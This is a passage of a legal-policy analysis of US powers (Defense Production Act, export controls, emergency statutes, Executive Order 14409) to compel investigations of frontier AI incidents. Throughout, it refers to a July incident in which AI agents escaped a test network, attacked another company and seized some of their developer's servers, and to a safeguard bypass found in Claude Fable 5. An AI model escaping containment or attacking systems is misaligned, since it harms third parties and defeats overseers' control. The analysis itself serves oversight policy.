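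The case therefore leaves unsettled how far the doctrine restrains a President. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) says the majority "fractured sharply" over it. A developer that invoked the doctrine might still win more than three votes. The dissenters, Justices Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Brett Kavanaugh, had all joined the 2022 majority in *West Virginia v. EPA*, which applied the doctrine to climate rules for power stations. An inquiry into a domestic software company looks more like that case than a dispute over foreign trade.

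The developer's best argument would start with the fact that no President has used an old statute to send private experts into an AI company against its will. Roberts gave weight to a similar lack of precedent when he noted that no earlier President had used the 1977 law to impose tariffs. The industry is now one of the most valuable in the country, and investigators would see some of its most closely guarded secrets. Congress is debating the subject, and when it has wanted an agency to compel evidence after accidents, it has granted the power expressly, as it did for the National Transportation Safety Board. The developer would conclude that general words about national defence or unfair business practices are not enough.

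The government could reply that agencies ordinarily investigate what happened. The tariffs moved enormous sums of money and changed national trade policy, whereas an inquiry into one escape would not decide which models a company may build or sell. An order could also protect the company's secrets with confidentiality terms. If a statute already lets the agency demand records, the government can use it to demand records on a new subject without stretching vague language.

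This reply is much stronger for a narrow demand than for a broad one. An agency that asked for the logs of a single incident, under a statute that expressly authorises subpoenas, would probably win. A standing rule that every frontier developer must admit private investigators, let them rerun its models and make the repairs they recommend would look like a new system of regulation. A court would probably ask where Congress had authorised it, and even justices who avoid the major questions doctrine might well ask the same.

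### What Executive Order 14409 does

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, avoids most of these legal problems because it does not require developers to do anything. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, cites the Constitution and the laws in general as its authority, but no specific statute. It contains no provision on reporting or investigating AI incidents.

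Section 3 directs several agencies to design "a voluntary framework". Under it, a developer can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. An earlier draft, which the President withdrew on 21 May, reportedly had a 90-day window, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The firm adds that the signed order does not specify what happens to companies that stay out, so agencies have room to create incentives for joining. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order does not let the government stop a launch.

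The Director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are covered by using a classified test of how well a model can hack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this official both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside check and no public definition. An order on investigations would have the same problem if it used the same definition. Outsiders could not tell which incidents should trigger an inquiry, and a model that was dangerous for reasons other than hacking might not be covered.

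Companies would probably cite section 3(c) of the order against any compulsory investigation. It provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models. This limits how agencies may interpret section 3, but it does not ban such requirements or reduce any power that agencies hold under a statute. Section 5 separately preserves those powers.

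A licence, a preclearance and a permit are all permissions that a company needs before it acts. An investigation examines an event that has already happened, and the developer can go on training and releasing models while investigators read the logs and interview engineers. Section 3(c) therefore does not cover the inquiry.

An order that barred a developer from releasing its next model until it had accepted investigators would be a harder case, because the condition would amount to preclearance. EY, the consultancy, thinks mandatory preclearance would probably need legislation, except where it relates to government purchasing. But even here, section 3(c) would only prevent an agency from claiming that section 3 gave it the power. The President could also amend the clause with another order. In practice, the clause is a political constraint, since the same document begins by rejecting "overly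 burdensome regulation" and reversing that position would be embarrassing.

### The standard clauses

Executive Order 14409 requires agencies to carry it out "consistent with applicable law". Most modern orders include this clause, and an order on investigations almost certainly would too. Under the clause, an agency with no statutory power to inspect a company's files still has none. The clause also makes the order harder to challenge in court, because government lawyers can argue that the President asked for nothing unlawful. An investigation order could therefore survive a lawsuit and still achieve nothing against a developer that refused to cooperate.

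Under the other clause, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government "or any other person". If an order told the Commerce Department to investigate every escape and the department did nothing, a company whose systems the agents had broken into could not use the order to make the department act, and neither could an investigator whom the developer had refused access.

The developer could still challenge an investigation in court. Courts cannot directly review the President's own actions under the Administrative Procedure Act, the main statute on how agencies make decisions, but Richards notes that they can set aside agency actions that carry out his orders if those actions conflict with a statute. Victims of an incident could not rely on the order to demand an investigation.

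### Rulemaking and paperwork

An agency can issue binding rules for a whole class of companies only if a statute lets it make rules on the subject. Even then, the Administrative Procedure Act normally requires the agency to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and explain its final decision, which often takes a year or more. A general duty to admit investigators after every serious incident would need such a rule.

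An agency would not need to go through public notice and comment to make a demand of one company under an existing investigative power. Nor would it need to do so to publish a list of recommended investigators that nobody had to use, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts general statements of policy. The Act also exempts military and foreign affairs functions, and it lets an agency skip notice and comment for "good cause", such as a real emergency, though courts tend to read the good cause exception narrowly. If an agency called a binding duty "guidance" to save time, developers would have an easy ground for a lawsuit.

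Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies within a year, even if answering is voluntary. Approval normally requires two public comment periods, of 60 and then 30 days, although the office can move faster in an emergency. If the agency skips approval, the government cannot penalise a company for failing to answer.

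An agency probably could not avoid the approval requirement on the grounds that only a few companies train frontier models, because the office's regulations presume that questions to all or most of an industry reach ten or more companies. The task force was working on national standards for reporting safety incidents when it met on 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. An agency would very likely need approval before turning those standards into a common form. It generally would not need approval to question OpenAI alone about the July breach, since the Act exempts investigations of specific companies.

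### How long a directive lasts

A President can amend or revoke an executive order at any time, including one that a predecessor signed. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* gives the example of an order that made federal contractors tell employees they did not have to join a union. New Presidents reversed the policy in 1993, 2001 and 2009. President Trump likewise rescinded President Biden's 2023 order on AI at the start of his second term.

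President Trump's term ends in January 2029. A developer that objected to an investigation could spend much of the time until then in court and hope that the next President dropped the policy. Trump might drop it sooner himself, given how quickly he withdrew the May draft of his order. A duty in an agency's final rule would be harder to undo, because a new administration would normally need another round of public notice and comment to repeal it.

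## Can the Defense Production Act compel records, testimony and inspection?

The Defense Production Act probably allows the government to compel existing records and sworn testimony if it can connect the incident to national defence. The Act is a 1950 statute that lets the President direct industry, and gather information from it, for national defence. It also allows inspection of premises and property, but officials probably could not use it to run a developer's model, and it gives private investigators no powers of their own. Most of the Act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

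### Is the Act still in force?

Congress renews most of the Act for short periods, and sometimes late. Its main powers lapsed on 30 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains that a law passed that November revived them until 30 January 2026, and an updated edition from February 2026 adds that the annual defence bill then extended them to 30 September 2026. They now expire on 11 December under Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law, which the Congressional Record (2026) reproduces. President Trump signed that law on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

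The same law funds the government until that day. Congress still had no replacement on 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reports that the White House has suggested another stopgap lasting until 31 March. The last three extensions were all part of larger spending or defence bills, so a fourth is likely. But Congress missed the deadline in 2025 and could do so again.

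If the Act lapses, agencies cannot place new priority contracts, though they can arguably still place orders under contracts they have already awarded, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The power to obtain information under section 705 might last longer. The section's official text in the U.S. Code, *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the President use that power while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter".

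A developer that received a subpoena on 15 December could object that section 705 is one of the expiring provisions, and that without the main powers there is little left to administer. The government would reply that the two-year clause would be pointless if the section 705 power expired with the other provisions. The government's reading is more natural, but a subpoena issued before the lapse would be easier to defend than an inquiry opened after it.

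### What section 705 allows

The Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information from any person, including a company, "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". According to LegalFix's copy of the section, the President can require people to keep records and submit reports, take sworn testimony, and inspect books, records, premises or property.

Executive Order 13603 of 2012 delegates most of the President's powers under the Act to the heads of agencies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, regularly uses section 705 to require defence suppliers to answer questionnaires. In November 2026 the bureau and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 organisations about obstacles to additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), which Newsroom America links to the Act. Using the Act to demand the logs of an AI escape would be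 much less familiar.

According to PolicyRisk's summary of the section, officials must first meet two conditions. A competent official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. After an AI incident, an official would meet the first condition by writing a memorandum that names the event, the records wanted and the connection to national defence. The company could use the second condition to delay. If the FBI already held the logs, the company could tell Commerce to get them from the FBI. It probably couldn't point to a report it had published itself, because a company isn't an agency.

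The company can usually keep its original documents and hand over copies certified under oath. Anyone who receives a subpoena may bring a lawyer and make a record of their own testimony, according to FindLaw's copy of the section.

If the company refuses to obey a subpoena, the government can ask a federal district court to order compliance, and defying that order is contempt. That part of section 705 covers testimony and documents but doesn't mention inspections. If the company kept inspectors out, the government would probably rely on section 706, which allows courts to issue injunctions against violations of the Act. Wilful refusal is also a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer. Contempt fines can be far larger and can grow daily, so they would probably put more pressure on the company to comply.

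Section 705 also bars anyone from publishing or disclosing information that a company provides and asks to keep confidential, unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who wilfully leaks such information faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to provide it.

### The 2023 reporting order

The federal government has made one large attempt to use these powers on AI. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department in section 4.2 to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. The companies had to report:

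- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training from attack;
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do dangerous things, and what the company had done in response.

Until Commerce set a different threshold, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the figure the state laws later adopted. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. At full theoretical speed, a cluster of that size would perform 10^26 operations in about eleven and a half days.

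The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun requiring developers to report. On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, companies would have had to notify the bureau of any training run above the threshold that was under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

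The proposed questions could have covered the safety and reliability of models, so the bureau could have asked about a model's escape from a test network. But an escape would not have triggered a report. If one happened shortly after a company had answered, the government might not have learned about it until the next round of questions.

Republican lawmakers and free-market groups objected that Congress had passed the Act to secure supplies for national defence and had never approved regulation such as a permanent reporting duty for AI companies. Other critics thought the amount of computing used to train a model was a poor guide to its danger, or worried that a government file on every leading developer's security would attract spies.

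President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The bureau never finalised its rule, and no court decided whether the Act allowed the order or the rule. A future administration could cite the government's earlier use of section 705 to ask about AI safety. Under *Loper Bright*, though, a court would give little weight to an interpretation that the government held for less than 15 months and then dropped.

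### Does the cause of an AI incident fall within the Act?

The President may demand information that is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion," to administer or enforce the Act. This wording gives him broad authority, but the information must still relate to something the Act covers.

The government's best argument would rely on the clause that allows studies of industry's ability to support national defence. The armed forces buy AI from private companies, so officials need to know whether those companies can keep their models under control. Officials studying whether the military could depend on OpenAI could reasonably ask how the company lost control of some of its servers in July. The Act's definition of national defence also includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, which would strengthen the argument if the model involved was good at hacking.

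Recent administrations have interpreted national defence broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Energy Department committed $42 million to a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, citing a presidential finding that gas capacity was critical to defence operations. Grabow's *The Defense Production Act* (2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, criticises Presidents of both parties for subsidising favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". These examples give the government only limited support against a developer with good reason to fight a subpoena, because companies that receive subsidies have no reason to challenge the definition in court.

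The developer would argue that a study of an industry's capabilities is about what the industry can supply, and that finding out who dismissed a security alert at one company on 5 July looks more like an attempt to assign blame. The government could answer that nobody can judge a supplier's reliability without examining its failures. Subject to Fourth Amendment limits on searches, courts usually enforce an agency's subpoena if the subject is within the agency's authority and the records are reasonably relevant. The government would therefore probably win a dispute over the logs of one serious escape, but would find it harder to justify a demand for every record of how the company trains its models.

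The Paperwork Reduction Act requires the government to get approval before sending out an industry-wide questionnaire, which is the clearest example of a study. Questioning a single company avoids that delay but looks less like a study. Commerce could open a study of how developers contain the models they test, send its first detailed demand to the company whose model had just escaped, and seek approval for an industry-wide questionnaire in the meantime. The company might object that the wider study was only a pretext, so Commerce would have to carry out that study.

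### New tests and running models

Section 705 lets officials require reports, so they can make a company write an explanation of an incident as well as hand over documents it already has. They can also order the company to keep records, which could be their most urgent demand on the day they learn of the incident.

Officials can only send such an order once they know about a problem. A standing regulation that required developers to keep test logs for a fixed period would also protect earlier records, such as the messages that OpenAI erased on 6 July. The Defense Production Act has its own procedure for regulations, with at least 30 days for public comment, so the government could make such a rule fairly quickly. It would still face the same objection as the 2024 proposal.

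Running a model again is harder to justify under the statute. Officials might argue that the model is the company's property and that inspecting it means running it, as inspecting an engine can mean starting it. The company would answer that the power to inspect property appears in a list that begins with books and records, and that reading a file is different from running a model on the company's own chips. It could add that restarting a model that had just attacked another company would be dangerous.

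Officials could instead tell the company to run the tests itself and report the results. But if "reports" covered that, the government could order almost any experiment, so a court would probably look for a narrower meaning. Section 4.2 of the 2023 order called for test results but did not instruct companies to run particular tests. A demand for the results of tests already carried out is therefore much easier to defend in court. The government would probably need the company's agreement for a rerun like the one Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

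### Can a private investigator use the power?

Section 705 gives its powers to the President, who can delegate them to officials. So METR could not issue a subpoena or demand entry to a developer's offices, even if the government put it on an approved list. Its staff could help officials decide what to ask for, sit in while they questioned engineers, and analyse the records afterwards.

A developer could argue that section 705's confidentiality rule forbids the government from sharing the developer's records with an outside nonprofit, especially one that also works with its competitors. The safest option would be for the government to hire the investigators as temporary experts and hold them to the same secrecy rules as other officials. The Act already lets the government set up a pool of industry executives who volunteer to be called into government service, according to the Congressional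 Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). But investigators who join the government for the inquiry are no longer third parties, and officials could decide which questions they pursue.

The public could also learn less than it did from the outside report on the July breach. Under section 705, the company could ask for all its confidential information to stay secret, and only the President could override the request, on national defence grounds. A directive could require officials to publish a summary without the protected information, but they would probably have to negotiate the wording with the company.

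### A demand after an incident like July's

Suppose that agents escape from a test again, attack another company and take control of some of their developer's servers. The Commerce Department defines its inquiry as a study of whether the developer can control models that the government may rely on for defence. It then sends the developer a demand designed to avoid the gaps in the July investigation.

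| What Commerce demands | Likely result | What the company would contest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts and messages from the first breach to the last | It gets those that still exist | The length of the period and the cost of reconstructing records |
| Security alerts, and the decision to restart testing | It gets most of them | Access to confidential advice from its lawyers |
| Sworn testimony from engineers and managers | It gets the testimony, with lawyers present | The number of witnesses and questions about other projects |
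| Results of earlier safety tests | It probably gets them | The relevance of models that took no part |
| Inspection of the affected servers | It probably gets in, perhaps after going to court | Exposure of customers' data and unrelated research |
| Supervised use of the model | Doubtful | Whether "inspection" includes running a model, and whether doing so is safe |
| Copies of the records for outside investigators | Possible if they work for Commerce, doubtful otherwise | Disclosure of trade secrets |
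| Repairs before testing resumes | Nothing | Section 705 covers only information |

The first three demands cover much of what OpenAI kept outside the July inquiry. Sworn testimony would also make it riskier for staff to give misleading answers. The main drawback is that the company could delay the inquiry for months by going to court, whereas OpenAI let in the investigators it chose within about ten days of announcing that its models were responsible. Commerce could reduce the delay by demanding the logs and security alerts first and leaving the model for later.

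### Why priority orders fit less well

Title I, the best-known part of the Act, lets the President require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work. The Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in early 2026. But Title I works through purchases, so the government would have to order something from the developer, such as an analysis of the incident. The developer would then be investigating itself as a paid contractor.

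The government could argue that access to the model is a service it wants to buy. A court would probably ask why officials were using a power meant for purchasing to investigate a company when section 705 covers investigations directly. A priority order would make more sense for supplies the inquiry needed. If no secure computers were available to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts, the government could require a cloud company to put that job first.

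Title I also requires the President to judge that an order is necessary or appropriate for national defence. The Congressional Research Service describes a second condition, that the material must be scarce and essential. Under the statute's wording, that condition applies only to controls on a material's general distribution in the civilian market, so a single order for computing time would not have to meet it.

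The DPA Modernization Act, a pending bill, would extend the DPA's expiring powers until 2031 but allow priority orders under Title I only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. If it became law, the President would have to declare a national emergency before using Title I after most AI incidents. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026, but as of August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service.

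### What voluntary agreements could add

Section 708 lets companies make agreements with each other for national defence, with government approval and some protection from antitrust law. Unlike section 705, it is permanent. President Trump used it for munitions in a memorandum of 11 June 2026, after finding that conditions "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*). CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the Pentagon wanted companies from across the defence industry to discuss supply problems together.

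Frontier developers could use this kind of agreement to settle the terms of an investigation in advance. They could agree on how long to keep logs and which events would trigger an inquiry, and they could agree to let investigators follow an incident from the first fault to the repair. Section 708 could also ease the antitrust concerns about the standards meetings planned under the White House Accord.

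Such an agreement would take time to set up. The munitions effort took nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. A developer could also decline to join the agreement, or sign it and then refuse access when an incident occurred. The government could then subpoena the logs and testimony under section 705, but it would have no equally clear way to get the promised access to a running model.

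## Can the government hold back a model's release or export until an investigation is accepted?

In practice, the government can hold a model back for at least a few weeks, and a company may make major promises to get it released. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls that forced two Anthropic models offline. It lifted the controls after Anthropic promised to report security risks and work with officials on future releases. The government could ask for an outside investigation in a similar bargain, but its legal authority would be doubtful because no court has decided whether giving someone access to an AI model counts as an export.

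### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that it had found a way round the safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

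At 5:21 pm the next day, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, including those inside the United States and on its own staff. News Times (2026) reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed. He gave no details of the security problem, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government kept the letter confidential, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

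The administration and Anthropic disagree about what led to the decision. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both accounts. David Sacks, the White House's former AI czar, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the technique revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026).

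Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, and Anthropic's foreign staff, use Mythos 5 without a licence. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he removed the licence requirement from both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

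In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks and report them, to agree release procedures with the government for current and future models, and to disclose malicious use of the two models, according to the final letter as reported in Baran's *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce said it could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

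That exchange is the closest precedent for allowing a release on the condition that the company accepts an investigation. None of the promises gives an outside investigator access, but Commerce could have asked for that too.

### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI received no order to do so. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that Lutnick had spoken to Sam Altman about the model on 24 June and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. When the limited release began on 26 June, OpenAI said publicly that it was acting at the government's request. Neither side has published a legal basis for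 the request.

Commerce's testing centre for frontier models, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. The public launch followed on 9 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had received a green light from the government. A White House official rejected the phrase, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

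If the official is right, OpenAI could have launched in June without breaking any law. But Commerce had just forced a rival's models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to wait.

### Is access to a model an export?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require licences for sending sensitive goods, software and technology abroad. Under its rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Commerce can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without a public rule. It has used these letters fairly often to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

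Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited for his order. One was a rule that covers exports likely to reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to every foreign national, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

The other was the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security. It allows interim controls, but only on technologies identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to. A company could argue in court that Commerce had skipped a required step, unless an earlier review had already covered models of this kind.

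Sending model weights abroad is the clearest case of an export, because anyone who has the weights can run the model. It is less clear whether a user in Toronto who types a question into Fable 5 has received an export, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the user gets only an answer. In advice published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce took the position that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Lawmakers probably would not have needed the bill if Commerce already had that power.

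The government's best reply is that access to a model gives away part of the technology itself, because a rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program without its source code is not a deemed export, even though a skilled person could laboriously reconstruct that code. Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory that a particular answer could be controlled technology if someone needed it to build a controlled cyberattack tool. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such tool.

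A rule that took effect on 19 November also does little to settle whether a chatbot's reply is an export. It covers remote use of computing power by companies based in China and some other countries, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. It requires a licence for chips and related technology going to the data centres that serve those companies.

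No judge ruled on the June order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers, and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). A developer that sued next time couldn't rely on the usual claim that an agency had acted arbitrarily, because the 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review. The developer would have to show that Commerce had gone beyond the statute or violated the Constitution.

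### Could a licence depend on an investigation?

The bureau routinely attaches conditions to export licences, and breaking a condition is an export violation. Suppose a developer's agents have attacked another company and the developer wants to release its next model. Commerce could send the developer an "is informed" letter and then offer a licence that stays valid only while investigators from an approved list can read the logs and interview staff. The State, Defense and Energy departments would normally review the licence application, but Commerce doesn't need their approval to send the letter.

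A court that reached the question would probably want the condition to serve the purpose of the export control. The government could argue that it must know why the developer lost control of one model before it lets people abroad use the next. This argument would be persuasive if foreign spies had stolen weights during the incident, or if the fault had let outsiders switch off the model's safeguards. It would be much weaker after a breach like July's, because why OpenAI's agents could reach one another inside a test network has little to do with whether a customer in France should have access to a different model.

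Commerce could avoid some of this argument by using the June method. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, so Anthropic's promises weren't licence conditions. Breaking them would not in itself be an export violation, but it could lead Commerce to reimpose the controls. If a company promised to accept an investigation in the same way, Commerce wouldn't have to show in advance that the law let it demand one.

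Delaying a release costs enough to make most developers take a demand for an investigation seriously. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, argues in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that a developer earns back much of the cost of a leading model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. Each week of delay uses up some of that time, so a company might reasonably prefer having investigators in its offices for six weeks to losing six weeks of sales.

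Holding back a release or export puts only limited pressure on a company. Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from other users. A developer that could verify nationality could comply with the same letter and keep selling at home, though losing foreign customers would still hurt. The letter also shut out foreign employees, some of whom Anthropic might have needed to fix the fault. A company whose release is held back can still test models internally, which is how the July attack began. Commerce also has little leverage over a company with nothing to launch and few foreign users.

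The Commerce Department wouldn't need a bargain if an escaped agent copied a model's weights to a server abroad. That would look much more like an ordinary export, and the 2018 Act lets the department subpoena records and testimony to enforce export controls, so it could investigate directly. But government officials would run the inquiry, and they would be looking for an export violation.

### Emergency economic powers

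The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 might support an investigation requirement, because it lists "investigate" among the President's powers and lets the President require people to keep records and provide information under oath. In *Learning Resources*, the 2026 tariff case, the Supreme Court held that the statute's general power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. A demand for records would have stronger legal support than the tariffs did, because the statute explicitly authorizes it.

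However, the statute requires the President to first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from outside the United States. He can then act on transactions and property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The July attack came from OpenAI's own agents, in a test OpenAI had designed. Government lawyers might point to foreign investors in the company as the foreign interest, but that reasoning would cover almost every large American firm, and the threat would still have started in the United States. The statute would fit far better if a foreign intelligence service had hijacked the agents.

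The statute also stops the President from restricting the import or export of "informational materials", such as books, films and news. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Legion argued in its complaint that Fable 5 and its answers qualify too. Courts haven't decided whether AI models are covered. The exception would matter most if the President tried to cut off access to a model to obtain an investigation. Asking a company for its logs doesn't stop anyone from sending or receiving information, so the exception is less of an obstacle to a demand for records that otherwise meets the statute's terms.

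### Technology supply chains

Executive Order 13873, which President Trump signed in 2019, is based mainly on the same emergency statute. It lets Commerce ban a technology transaction, or allow it on conditions, when a foreign adversary controls the supplier and the risk is serious. Commerce used this power in 2024 to ban antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company.

Commerce might require an outside monitor as a condition of letting a product stay on the market. But Congress and the President aimed these powers at foreign suppliers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay notes that the order was designed for imports and that officials must decide which countries or people are adversaries. The order does not normally cover an American developer that trains its own model in American data centres. Commerce would have a better case if the model that escaped had come from a Chinese company and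 an American firm was merely running it. Even then, Commerce could examine the Chinese supplier's product but would not gain any general power over American developers.

These rules are separate from the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which concerned defence contractors.

### Is the voluntary process a licence in practice?

Ball argued in June that the voluntary tests in Executive Order 14409 would work as a licence, and he thought the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had proved him right. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who decide, knows how to qualify. He expected that, without a standard, officials would refuse any company's request to release a powerful model to the public.

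That prediction was too strong, since GPT-5.6 reached the public about two weeks after its limited launch. His point about the missing standard has held up better. Anthropic had followed something close to the voluntary route, with the US government helping to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. A source close to the company told Axios that officials had known the release date and hadn't objected. Commerce still intervened three days after the launch. An incident investigation without written terms would have the same weakness. A company could let investigators in, answer every question and still not know whether it could release its next model.

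Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, worries more about favouritism. In an interview before the Fable 5 order, he said the National Security Agency director's discretion under the executive order could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it is clashing with, like Anthropic (CBN, *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*). Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon by then, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated when Commerce acted.

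The administration says it was responding to what the models could do. A person familiar with the GPT-5.6 talks told Axios that the government had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's launch was delayed even though the company was on better terms with the White House than Anthropic was, which is some evidence that the administration was not simply pursuing a vendetta against Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request and kept control of its launch, while Anthropic received an order backed by penalties. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had already refused a request, that could explain the difference. It would also mean that this administration may issue an order when a company refuses a request.

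Kessler came close to confirming this at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they ignored the process in the June order. A week earlier, the White House had said that release decisions belonged entirely to the companies.

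### When pressure becomes unlawful

The Supreme Court's leading recent case on informal pressure is *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, a unanimous 2024 decision. Maria Vullo ran New York's financial regulator. According to the NRA, she told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in pursuing Lloyd's unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Court held that the NRA could sue. Officials may try to persuade or sharply criticise a company, but they may not threaten it with government action in order to punish or suppress someone's speech.

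Courts tell persuasion from a threat by considering the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company felt threatened and whether anyone mentioned consequences. The request to OpenAI would be a close case. Altman called the talks a "collaborative back and forth", and no public account describes an explicit threat. But Lutnick controlled export licences, had just used that power on a competitor and had discussed the launch with Altman. The same request would look more threatening now that Kessler has told companies what may follow if they don't cooperate.

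Even a clear threat wouldn't be enough for a developer to win under *Vullo*, because *Vullo* is about threats used to suppress speech. If Commerce said it would delay a model until investigators had read the logs of an attack, it would be trying to get information about an incident rather than suppress speech. The developer could argue that releasing a model is itself a form of speech, but courts haven't settled that, and the government would answer that it was concerned about the model's ability to hack.

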